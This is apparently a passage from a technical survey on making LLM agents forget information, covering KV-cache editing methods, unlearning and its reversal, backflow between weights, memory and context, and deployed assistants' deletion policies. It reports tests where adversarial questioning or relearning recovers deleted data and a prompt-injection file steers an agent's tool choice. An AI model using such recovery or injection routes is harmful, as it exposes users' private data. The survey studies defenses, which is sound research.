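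Most models gave the latest value after only a few updates, which is more realistic than 300 for a fact such as a home address. These studies therefore show that replaced values stay available to a model, but not how often an agent would reveal one. The benchmark by Xie, Wang and colleagues included requests to replace a single fact. With GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, every system they tested gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but under adversarial questioning, no system kept the old value hidden more than 30.5% of the time.

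### The address in the same session and in a new one

Suppose the software deletes the record "lives at 12 Alder Road", along with its embedding, while the woman's Thursday session is still open. The deletion changes nothing in that session, so the address remains in the context and in the draft order. If she now writes "Go ahead and order it", the agent will probably have the bookcase sent to Alder Road.

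If the agent also reads her request to forget where she lives, it may stop mentioning the address, but a determined questioner could probably still get the agent to reveal it.

Selective replay would rerun the session from just before the agent retrieved the address. The agent would keep her request for a bookcase, and its summary would no longer say that the depot is ten minutes from her home. But because her later messages stay fixed, a reply such as "Yes, that depot is fine" might answer a question the agent never asked in the replay.

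A new session on Friday would start without Thursday's context and could not retrieve the deleted record. But if the software had deleted only that record, the agent could still read its note about the depot and perhaps Monday's archived messages.

All this applies only if her request leads to a deletion. Xie, Wang and colleagues asked their questions in new sessions and found that many memory systems never acted on the request. A basic retrieval system stored the request as another message. Mem0, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 8.5% of the forgetting tests, and when it failed, it usually gave the information the user had asked it to forget.

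## Whether an item can be cut out of the working state

Selective replay recomputes the session from the point where the item arrived. If a user gave her address at the start of a long session, that is nearly the whole session. Cutting the address out of the KV cache and keeping everything else would take much less computation. In 2026 several research groups tested ways of doing this.

### Two routes from a passage to an answer

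Removing a passage's entries from the cache stops new tokens from attending to the passage directly. They can still get information from it by attending to the tokens that followed it, whose cached vectors the model computed with the passage in context.

An item can have most of its influence through this indirect route. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule, such as that an agent may cancel an order only if it is pending, along with the order's status. After a model had read all this, Li replaced the cached vectors for the status with those for a different status. An 8-billion-weight Llama model still decided according to the old status unless Li also recomputed everything after the status.

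The models had apparently computed the decision while reading and stored it in the vectors of a few later tokens, often punctuation marks or line breaks. Replacing the vectors at the eight most influential positions produced 74–79% of the full change in the decision, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions. Li estimates that the status's own entries drive less than 1% of the decision, though the figure for a Mistral model was about 14%. When a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights reasoned step by step before deciding, however, it read the status again, and replacing the status alone was enough to change the decision.

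Summaries can carry information in the same way. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model summarizes a block of its own reasoning, and the software then hides the block but keeps the summary's cached vectors. Recomputing those vectors from the summary's text alone lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, so the original vectors must have held useful information from the block that was missing from the text.

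### Removing only the item's own entries

Yao and colleagues tried the simple cut in 30 sessions from each of their three test suites. The table shows how often the agent then leaked the item, and how far its tool calls were from those of an agent that had never received it:

| What the software removed | Leaks, AgentDojo | Leaks, LongMemEval | Leaks, ToolSandbox | Difference in tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
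| Nothing | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| The item's entries | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| The item's entries and everything derived from it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The cut greatly reduced leaks in AgentDojo but barely reduced them in ToolSandbox. It also made the agents' actions less like the reference agent's than removing nothing did.

Yao and colleagues attribute the remaining leaks to the later vectors. But the agents had also repeated the item in their answers, and sometimes in a summary or plan, and the cut left that text in place. Removing the derived material as well stopped the leaks, which suggests that the repeated text caused many of them, though this test can't separate the two causes.

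A cut can also do damage by leaving a gap. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its queries and keys through angles that grow with the position, so that the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. When the software deletes $d$ tokens, every later token moves $d$ places forward. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, write the correction as

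$$\tilde k_{i-d} = R_{i-d}\,R_i^{-1}\,k_i, \qquad \tilde v_{i-d} = v_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$. The correction undoes the old rotation and applies the new one. It leaves the values as they were, so anything they took from the deleted passage is still there.

Some software for running models already treats these as different operations. *Leyline*, a system by Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler (2026), can splice a passage out of the cache and correct the positions. It has a separate mode for "semantic forgetting", which recomputes the cache for the text that follows the edit.

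### KVEraser's steering block

Li and colleagues designed KVEraser to counteract both routes while leaving the later entries alone. It replaces the passage's keys and values with a steering block, a set of artificial keys and values of the same length. If $p$ is the text before the passage and $s$ the text after it, the edited cache is

$$\widehat{KV} = KV_p \oplus KV_{\text{steer}} \oplus KV_s,$$

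where $\oplus$ joins the parts in order. $KV_p$ and $KV_s$ come unchanged from the original cache. Because the block is as long as the passage, no token changes position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the later tokens contribute 5 to an attention output because the model read them after the passage, and would have contributed 2 without the passage. The block then has to contribute −3. Another question would give the later tokens different attention weights and require a different correction. The software makes the block before the question arrives, so the same block has to work for every question.

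To make the block, the software switches on a LoRA adapter with about 0.6% as many weights as the model. The model then processes the passage again, using the cache of the text before it. The resulting keys and values become the block, and the software switches the adapter off.

In training, the model first answers a question $u$ from a clean text that never contained the passage. Training then adjusts the adapter's weights, $\phi$, to make the same answer, $a_1, \dots, a_N$, as probable as possible with the edited cache. It does this by minimizing

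$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p\big(a_t \mid \widehat{KV}_\phi,\, u,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\big).$$

This objective rewards the right answers. It gives no reward for removing information from the cache.

The researchers first used 80,000 Wikipedia texts. Into each they inserted another 100-token Wikipedia passage, chosen for its similarity to the text. The model had to quote the words next to a given phrase. If the phrase came right before the inserted passage, the correct words were those right after the passage. Other questions concerned distant parts of the text, so that the adapter could not succeed by damaging the cache around the edit. A second stage used about 11,500 examples closer to the final tests.

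### How well KVEraser works

For the main test, Li and colleagues hid two sentences in a long text made from unrelated essays. The sentences gave different "magic numbers" for the same random key. After the model had read everything, the software erased the first sentence, and the researchers asked for the number. The numbers were random, so the model could not get the answer from its weights.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, KVEraser was nearly perfect at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Its one reported mistake was giving the right number twice. Over that range, its running time rose by 29.6%, while the time to recompute all the later text rose to 17.6 times its starting value.

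The difference arises because making the steering block requires processing only the passage, while recomputation requires processing all the text after it. Each new token attends to itself and every token before it. Suppose a passage of 50 tokens has 1,000 tokens before it and 20,000 after it. Making the steering block then takes about 51,000 comparisons between queries and keys in each attention head, and recomputing the later text takes about 220 million. The measured savings are much smaller because, with either method, the model must still process the question and generate an answer.

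A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights gave similar results. The last column of the table covers MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, for which the researchers had inserted a misleading passage into the documents:

| Method | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 32,000 tokens | Correct on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything after the passage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
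| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Recompute the first 15% of the later text | 22% | 29% | 79.0% |
| Remove the entries and correct the positions | 0% | 3% | 63.2% |
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 5% | 51% | 32.6% |

Full recomputation scores 100% on MuSiQue by design, because the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer without the misleading passage. In the number test, removing the entries failed because the Qwen3 model often gave the right number along with others that appeared in neither sentence. This supports Yao's finding that a simple cut can itself do harm.

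KVEraser's failures were more serious in realistic tasks. On three sets of questions about long documents, the Qwen3 model got 94 of 822 answers wrong, and nearly half of those relied on the erased passage. In another test, an agent imported a file containing instructions to choose the wrong tool. After KVEraser erased the file, the model still chose the wrong tool in 14 of 100 cases, each time the one the attacker had named.

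Li and colleagues tested erasing only one continuous passage at a time and assumed that the software already had the passage's location. The woman's address on Alder Road would appear in at least the retrieved record and the draft order, so the software would have to erase several passages from the same cache.

### When the leftover trace matters

KVEraser cancels a passage's influence but does not remove everything computed from it. It leaves every key and value after the passage unchanged, and the model has to read the passage to produce the steering block. Li and colleagues do not report trying to recover a passage from the block or from the later keys and values.

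A leftover trace of an item often doesn't matter. If a tool returned an outdated price, the user wants correct answers from then on, and a trace that no longer affects those answers is harmless. A malicious instruction is different, because it can do damage even if the agent follows it only occasionally.

The trace matters most when the item is private. KVEraser was trained and tested on ordinary questions with known answers. Someone trying to extract the address would ask unusual questions, like those that recovered items from every session in which Yao's team had told the model to forget. Anyone with a copy of the cache could also examine the later vectors directly, without the steering block.

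Reusing part of a cache can also carry over information from the text that preceded it. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) built a system that computes the vectors for a document once and inserts them into many different requests. If a user's message came before the document when the system computed the vectors, those vectors could carry information about the message into someone else's request. The paper gives an example of such a leak, and its system avoids the problem by computing the vectors in a separate request that contains nothing from a user. Similarly, if software reused the cached vectors for text after an erased passage but left out the steering block, nothing would cancel the passage's influence.

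The trace lasts only as long as the cached vectors. If the software has also removed the passage from the context text, a cache recomputed from that text will contain neither the passage nor its influence on later tokens' vectors.

Dropping cache entries does not always remove their information either. Many systems evict less important entries to save space. *IndexMem*, by Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), adds the evicted keys and values to a small matrix that the model can still read. Other models have a fixed-size running state from the start. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) studies Kimi Linear, in which some layers keep such a state and others keep an entry for every token. Hiding a statement's entries in the per-token layers does not change what the running state has already absorbed.

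### Recomputing a small part

Yu and colleagues recompute a small share of the text that follows a removed passage. Their software removes the passage, corrects the positions and waits for the next question. It then recomputes only the later sentences and paragraphs whose words are most similar to the question.

They tested this on 96 texts with hidden numbers like those used for KVEraser, and on five models with 8 to 235 billion weights. Recomputing 2% of the later tokens gave 89.6% to 100% correct answers. With the smallest model, recomputing whole sentences and paragraphs worked much better than recomputing the same number of single tokens chosen as most relevant, with 89.6% correct answers compared with 7.3%. On more natural questions, recomputing 5% came within 0.1 percentage points of rebuilding the whole cache and was 1.16 to 1.43 times as fast.

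The repaired parts are not completely free of the passage, because the recomputed tokens can still attend to earlier ones that the software did not repair. The software also chooses what to repair based on the question, so a later question about something else might use parts that still reflect the passage. Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired cache may retain deleted information, and that correct answers do not prove it was erased.

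### A model built for deletion

All these methods try to repair a cache in which later entries depend on earlier ones. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, avoid this dependence with a new kind of model, SMem. It divides the context into blocks of 64 tokens, and an encoder turns each block into vectors separately. A second part of the model, the reader, generates new text by attending to the tokens of the current block and the stored vectors of earlier blocks, but it never changes those vectors.

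If $C_j$ is the text of block $j$, the memory is the collection

$$M = \{\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots, \mu_B\}, \qquad \mu_j = \text{Enc}(C_j, j).$$

No other $\mu$ depends on $C_j$, so deleting $\mu_j$ leaves exactly the memory the model would have had if it had never encoded that block, as long as the other blocks keep their numbers. This holds for any model weights, whether or not training succeeded. The order of edits doesn't matter either. In a test, 100 random sequences of insertions and deletions that ended with the same blocks produced bit-for-bit identical memories and outputs.

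The guarantee is narrower than the counterfactual standard because it holds the text of the other blocks fixed. If the agent read the address in block 3 and wrote "the Riverside depot is closest" in block 7, deleting block 3 leaves that sentence in place. An agent that had never received the address would probably have written something else.

To test deletion, Wang and Liu planted a random eight-token sequence and a one-token answer in a text, then repeated the sequence at the end. Across 40 combinations of model, text length and distance, SMem gave the right answer between 3% and 82% of the time. After the researchers deleted the block containing the answer, SMem was right at most once in 384 attempts. Deleting a neighboring block changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

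Deletion was also fast. In a text of about 262,000 tokens, the largest model took about 0.13 seconds to delete a block and produce the next token, while a comparable transformer took 14 to 30 seconds to recompute the text after the block. The text was 256 times as long as the training texts, and the test measured only speed, not how well the model could use a text of that length.

SMem's main drawback is in predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. SMem's perplexity ranged from 4.7% lower to 2.8% higher than that of a similar transformer, depending on how the researchers trained the two. But a transformer with rotated queries and keys, as in the Llama and Qwen models above, did better than both. SMem's perplexity was 7.4–8.5% higher than this model's, and adding rotation to SMem closed 29–59% of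 the gap.

Developers have to train SMem from scratch, so they can't add it to an existing model. The largest version had only about 1.4 billion weights, and all versions were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, so it is unclear how much ability a leading model would lose if it were built this way.

### How much ability deletion can remove

Because SMem keeps its memory apart from its weights, Wang and Liu could measure how much each contributed to a task. They used small models that had learned to fill in rare words by copying them from other blocks. With the full memory available, the models were right about 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 36% when every block containing the word was deleted, and to 19% when the models had no access to the memory.

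Of the 60 percentage points, about 23 therefore came from other blocks, 18 from the stored vectors of the block with the gap, and 19 from the weights and the visible words around the gap. Deletion removed the contribution from other blocks but, although it was exact, could not remove the other two.

Even a perfect deletion from the context removes only what the deleted text contributed. The text supplied practically everything the model knew about the random answers in the earlier test, but it might add almost nothing to a fact already in the weights, such as the capital of Mongolia. SMem's context is a separate store by design, but its answers still combine what is in that store with knowledge from the weights.

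### The options compared

| Method | Is it exact? | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the item's entries | No | Almost nothing | Later vectors and any text that repeats the item |
| KVEraser | No, it imitates the right behavior | Grows mainly with the length of the item; needs a trained adapter | The same, plus the steering block |
| Recompute selected parts | No, it aims at the next question | 2–5% of the later tokens in the main tests | Most later vectors and any text that repeats the item |
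| Recompute all later vectors | Yes, if the rest of the text stays as it is | Grows with the amount of later text | Any text that repeats the item |
| Selective replay | Yes, under its three conditions | Recomputes the later text and rewrites what depended on the item | Nothing in the session, but copies outside it |
| SMem | Yes, if the rest of the text stays as it is | One block per deletion; needs a new kind of model | Any text that repeats the item |

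The weights stay the same with every method, so anything the model learned about the item in training remains too.

Text that repeats the item is a problem for every method except selective replay, and it can be hard to find. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a search through the later turns of 96 test conversations for wording from deleted answers. The search found matches in 24 conversations. Some were probably coincidental, because the later turns came from unrelated sources, and the search generally missed summaries of the deleted text and conclusions drawn from it.

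## How deleted information returns between weights, memory and context

An agent's weights, external memory and context can each hold a copy of the same fact, so a fact deleted from one can return from another. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang and colleagues call this backflow.

Suppose a clinic's agent keeps notes on patients and uses a model trained on the clinic's records. A patient asks the clinic to delete her diagnosis. If the model's developer removes it only from the weights, the agent's software can still retrieve an old note and put the diagnosis back into the context. If the clinic deletes only the notes, the model may produce the diagnosis from its weights in a later conversation, and the agent may save it as a new note. Later training on conversations that include the diagnosis could also return it to the weights.

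According to *Always-On Agents*, almost all research on deletion is about weights rather than memory or context, and little of it traces what an agent has derived from a deleted record.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Because retraining a model from scratch usually costs too much, most unlearning methods adjust the existing one. Ordinary training makes the right answers more probable by reducing a number called the loss. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set, the examples the model should forget. Since this can damage everything else the model does, gradient difference (GD) adds ordinary training on a retain set of examples to keep. It minimizes

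$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

KL minimization replaces the second term with a penalty for deviating from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set, but less strongly as they become improbable.

These objectives reward a model for making certain answers unlikely. They don't measure whether the information is still in the weights, and several studies suggest that it often is. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, concludes that gradient ascent teaches the model to treat the data it was meant to forget as a signal to behave differently, without truly removing the knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traces the effect to neurons that suppress the knowledge while leaving it in place. Further training, even on harmless data,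 could bring the knowledge back.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a reason why later training can restore deleted information. Existing unlearning methods mostly change a model's internal vectors along a few dominant directions, and later training easily reverses those changes. Changes along the minor directions are harder to reverse, so the paper's method concentrates on them.

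Any model can learn a fact by training on it, so retraining an unlearned model on the forgotten data itself is informative only if we check whether it learns faster than a model that never knew the fact. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the knowledge. The paper's new method slowed relearning, but a model retrained from scratch resisted it more.

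A different prompt can sometimes recover information that unlearning was meant to remove. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from key words in a question, and that emphasizing those words could restore the answers without changing the weights.

### Restoring knowledge through the context

Even after perfect unlearning, a model might still be able to use the removed knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In its example, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer removed every trace of tigers from a model, a user could restore the concept by writing the definition of a tiger in the prompt. To prevent this, the developer would also have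 to remove "big" and "striped", and the model could then no longer reason about zebras.

The paper is mainly concerned with knowledge such as how to make a bomb, which a capable model might work out from ordinary chemistry. It concludes that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. It offers an argument but no experiment, and it explicitly leaves out unlearning for privacy. A home address is different because it doesn't follow from general knowledge, and a user who types it into a prompt already knows it. In an agent, however, the software may retrieve the address from memory without any user typing it.

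*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) makes models unlearn an algorithm, then gives them hints of varying strength to test whether they can reinvent it. But the unlearning step only trains a model not to disclose the algorithm, so a model that recovers it might be drawing on what remains in its weights rather than reinventing it.

Later experiments suggest that context does not always fully restore unlearned knowledge. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models with 2 and 8 billion weights unlearn facts about fictitious authors, then asked about those authors with the answer in the prompt. All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using the supplied answers. In the smaller model, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method, and some answers were gibberish.

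This is an unintended side effect, and Peng and colleagues removed most of it by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for answering as it originally did when the fact is in the prompt. With three of the methods, average scores with the fact in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 in the smaller model and from 0.62 to 0.97 in the larger one. Scores without it changed by only about 2 to 3 percentage points.

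After improved unlearning, a model can use its context to answer a question that it can no longer answer from its weights, as we would expect if the two hold separate information. But ordinary unlearning also damages the model's ability to use a fact given in the prompt, which suggests that the model recalls facts and reads them from a prompt using some of the same mechanisms.

### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

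Wang and colleagues proposed Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU) in February 2026 to delete information from memory and weights together. Its memory system is a graph that links each raw memory to everything the agent derived from it, including summaries, reflections and entries in a knowledge graph. If $D_F$ is the set of memories to forget, the artifacts that depend on them are

$$\text{Dep}(D_F) = \{v : \text{some } m \in D_F \text{ leads to } v \text{ in the graph}\}.$$

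When a deletion request arrives, the software first puts the memories on a blocklist so that searches skip them at once. It then follows the graph, marking reflections as outdated and lowering each shared item's count of remaining references. It removes items whose count reaches zero. Finally, it deletes the memories and their embeddings.

The weights come next. SBU continues to train the model on the retain set, but on the forget set it pushes the model's predictions, $p_\theta$, toward those of an untrained model with random weights, $p_{\theta_0}$:

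$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_F T^2\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}).$$

KL measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are, $\lambda_F$ sets the strength of forgetting, and $T$ is a temperature that flattens both sets. The aim is to make the model uncertain instead of confidently wrong. $\lambda_F$ needs careful tuning, because values below 0.5 left accuracy on the forget set at 86%, and values of 3 or more cut accuracy on other questions to 66%.

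Memory has to come first because the model might otherwise retrieve the forgotten records during this training and learn them again.

The researchers tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows their results when the model had to forget 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column measures how well an attacker could tell whether the model had trained on a question, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

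| What was unlearned | Accuracy, forgotten questions | Accuracy, test questions | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Deleting only the memories barely reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions, which is consistent with the weights supplying what memory has lost. But a medical model can also answer exam questions it hasn't seen before. This one answered 78.4% of MedQA questions correctly with no memory at all, so a score of 73% doesn't show whether anything specific about the forgotten questions remains.

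The table gives even less evidence that information returns in the other direction. When the researchers unlearned only the weights and left the memory alone, accuracy was just 1.3 percentage points higher than when they treated both, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The main evidence for treating memory and weights together is that the attacker succeeded less often.

Separate tests of the memory gave clearer results. Accuracy on forgotten items fell from 78% to 14% on MedQA, from 84% to 30% on a second dataset and from 68% to 26% on a third, while accuracy on retained items changed by at most 2 points. In a simulated session, the share of searches that found a forgotten item fell from 100% to zero, as expected with a blocklist. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* treats these results as evidence of coordination in a controlled prototype, but not of complete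 removal.

### Records with more than one source

SBU's formal rule and its implementation treat shared records differently. The rule deletes everything in $\text{Dep}(D_F)$, and one of Wang and colleagues' conditions for success is that nothing derived from the deleted information remains in memory. But the software keeps an artifact if it still has another valid source, because deleting it would also destroy information the user wants to keep.

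The agent's note about the bookcase and the depot near the woman's home, for example, draws on both her address and her delivery request. The formal rule would delete the note, along with the delivery information in it. The implementation would keep the note because the delivery request is still valid, so it would still reveal roughly where she lives. Marking the note as outdated might discourage the agent from using it, but would leave the text in place.

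A better option is to rewrite the note from its remaining sources. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *AfterDeleteBench* with invented secrets. They gave an agent a secret, let the software copy it into a summary, and deleted the original record. A single question then recovered the secret from a 7-billion-weight model in 68% of cases, or 64% with unfamiliar kinds of secrets. Agents that had not received the secret never produced it. Recovery fell to zero when the software instead removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt it from the surviving records.

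The summaries in this experiment were exact copies of the records joined together, and the software knew every source. Real summaries paraphrase, and the list of their sources may be incomplete. Searching for a secret's exact wording would also miss a secret that a model can piece together from several records. In another test, three models reconstructed a whole code in 62% to 99% of cases when its parts were in separate records along with a public rule for combining them.

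Saleh and colleagues also measured what happens when an agent saves a recovered secret again. Of the 76 secrets that the 7-billion-weight model had revealed, it repeated all 76 in a new session when it had been free to save them, and 64 when the software had blocked it from saving them. Two other models showed no consistent effect. A filter on new records can prevent one form of backflow, but it doesn't remove the summary that revealed the secret.

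*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion in the same broad way, as removing the matching content and every message derived from it. This can affect a large part of an agent's memory. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a typical summary drew on more than a hundred turns of conversation because the model also read earlier summaries when it wrote new ones. Forgetting 1% of the turns then erased 74.8% of the derived memories. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If a summary draws on 137 turns and the user deletes 1% of all turns at random, the chance that the summary drew on at least one of them is

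$$1 - 0.99^{137} \approx 0.75.$$

Rebuilding that many summaries would preserve more information, but a model would have to rewrite most of the agent's memory. Developers could reduce the amount of rewriting by having the agent summarize smaller groups of messages.

### Secrets that no single record contains

Dependency tracking also misses information that never came from the deleted record. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses long simulated conversations containing 456 secrets. Someone states each secret outright, but ordinary messages also imply it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. Together they reveal a connection that none of them mentions.

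The researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret, along with everything derived from those messages. A model could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets when the researchers gave it the surviving evidence. The agents' own searches found that evidence less often, so an agent could seem to have forgotten a secret that was still recoverable from its memory. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete, recovery fell only to 39% to 76%.

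To make a secret unrecoverable, the software must break every combination of messages that implies it. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the smallest such combinations, the set of deleted messages $X$ has to include at least one message from each:

$$X \cap S \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

On average, each secret could be recovered from about 16 different combinations of messages. Deleting five or fewer well-chosen messages was always enough to break every combination, but identifying them was hard.

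The counterfactual standard would not require any of this, because a twin that had never been told the secret would still have the contract, the filing and the dinner booking, and could draw the same conclusion. Whether the agent has failed depends on what the user wanted. A user withdrawing a remark may be satisfied with an agent that behaves like the twin, but a user hiding a relationship probably would not be.

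### AUBench

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleted information returns from memory or the web. Their benchmark, AUBench, has 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. They trained two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on all the authors, then used GD, KL minimization or NPO to make them unlearn ten. They tested each model alone, with a Mem0 memory, with a search tool for a fixed set of web pages, and with both.

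They scored the answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score on the forgotten authors and the second is the score on the others:

| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama, GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
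| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3, before unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3, GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen3, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

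When Lin and colleagues tested the models alone, Qwen3 with KL minimization had the lowest score on the forgotten authors, 16.8. Its score rose to 30.1 with memory and to 36.9 in the full agent, the highest of any full agent. They conclude that memory can restore access to knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

This is hard to accept as it stands because, according to a note with one of the paper's figures, the memory and the web pages contained no record of the forgotten authors. If the note is right, the memory can't have supplied the missing facts. Elsewhere, however, the researchers describe the web pages as covering all 200 authors, and say they built the pages from the same profiles as the memory.

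Other explanations are possible. KL minimization had damaged Qwen3's answers about every author, so retrieved records may have raised its score by helping it write ordinary sentences again, whether or not the facts were right. Records about other authors may also have revived knowledge still in the weights. In an example from Qwen3 with NPO, the model alone left out the professions of an author's parents, but with memory it correctly said that the mother was a zoologist. The example doesn't show whether this fact came from the memory or the weights.

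Memory raised the KL model's score by 29.7 points for the other authors but only 13.3 for the forgotten ones. The memory may have had no records of the forgotten authors, or it may have had them but unlearning had made the model worse at using them, as Peng and colleagues found. Search can't explain the further rise to 36.9, because the full agent used the tool for only 0.5% of the questions about forgotten authors.

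Word overlap is also a weak measure of forgetting. Suppose the reference answer is "Her father was a lawyer and her mother was a zoologist", and a model answers "Her father was a baker and her mother was a florist". Both professions are wrong, but nine of the eleven words match, so the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 9}{11 + 11} \approx 82\%.$$

The correct answer "lawyer and zoologist" would score only 43%. Low scores can also mislead. With search alone, Qwen3 with GD gave no answer to 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, and it did almost as badly on the others. The main results also don't include scores for a model that never learned about the ten authors or for the original models with memory, so we don't know how much of each score is unrelated to forgetting. The benchmark shows that testing a model alone doesn't predict how an agent built on it will score, but it is weak evidence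 that forgotten facts came back from memory.

### A private address and a published fact

Developers can make deleted facts less likely to return from a model's weights by keeping those facts out of the weights during training. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) examined a model that had learned to look facts up in a database instead of storing them. After 12,228 deletions from its databases, the model produced the deleted answer without a search in 0.11% of cases. With search on, it still answered correctly between 0.7% and 13.6% of the time, apparently using similar entries. The rate was highest for databases with added entries that gave the same answer in other words, such as one naming Washington, D.C., as the seat of the US government.

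Most agents already treat a user's private address this way. Unlearning would therefore not protect the woman at 12 Alder Road, because her address isn't in the weights. External memory could still return it to the context, either from Monday's archived messages or from a new record that the agent writes from them. Her other errands could also narrow down where she lives, even after the software has deleted everything derived from the address.

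Return from the weights matters more for a widely published fact, such as a person's old court case that many newspapers covered. Deleting the agent's notes on the case would achieve little, because the model could describe it the next time someone mentioned the person's name, and the agent could save the description as a new note. Unlearning might make this less likely. But if the agent can search the web, it can find the case again, so the developer would also have to filter search results or answers.

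Some information belongs to both groups. If the woman's address had also been in the training data, the agent could delete every record of it, produce it again from the weights while filling in an order form, and save it as though she had just supplied it.

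## What deletion means in deployed assistants and in data protection law

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can store facts about a user separately from the chats in which the user mentioned them, so deleting a chat may not delete those facts. The companies explain the details on help pages, most of which are undated.

### Deleting a chat or a memory

In ChatGPT, a saved memory is a detail that the user asked it to remember or that it saved by itself. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, which has screenshots from June 2026, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and deleting the memory doesn't remove the information from past chats. To remove a fact, the user has to delete both the memory and the chats that contain it, and also check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. If the user turns memory off and later back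 on, ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats still in the history, which is a form of backflow.

ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again". It makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source.

A deleted ChatGPT chat disappears from the user's account immediately. Under *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI permanently deletes the chat within 30 days, unless the company has already removed the details that link it to the user or must keep it for security or legal reasons.

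Anthropic changed how Claude's memory works in 2026. In the older version, Claude summarized a user's chats, and the software updated the summary within 24 hours, dropping anything from deleted chats. The new version saves separate topics during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these topics remain when the user deletes the chat, so deleting only the chat now removes less than it did before. Users can open and delete each topic, which makes the new memory easier to inspect.

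Gemini's memory is more closely tied to its chats. In its privacy hub for Gemini, updated on October 26, 2026, Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalization. Instructions the user asked Gemini to save remain until the user deletes them. If human reviewers have read the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

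If users want to delete something Gemini learned from a connected app, Google tells them to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. Otherwise, Gemini could get the information again from either one.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the memory documentation | Undated, with screenshots from June 2026 | Undated, but mentions a deadline of September 9, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
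| Does deleting a chat remove what the assistant remembered from it? | Not a separately saved memory | No | It stops personalization from that chat, but saved instructions stay |
| When do changes to memory take effect? | No fixed time | From the next conversation | No fixed time; changes in connected apps may take days |
| How long can the company keep a deleted chat? | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to three years if human reviewers have read it |
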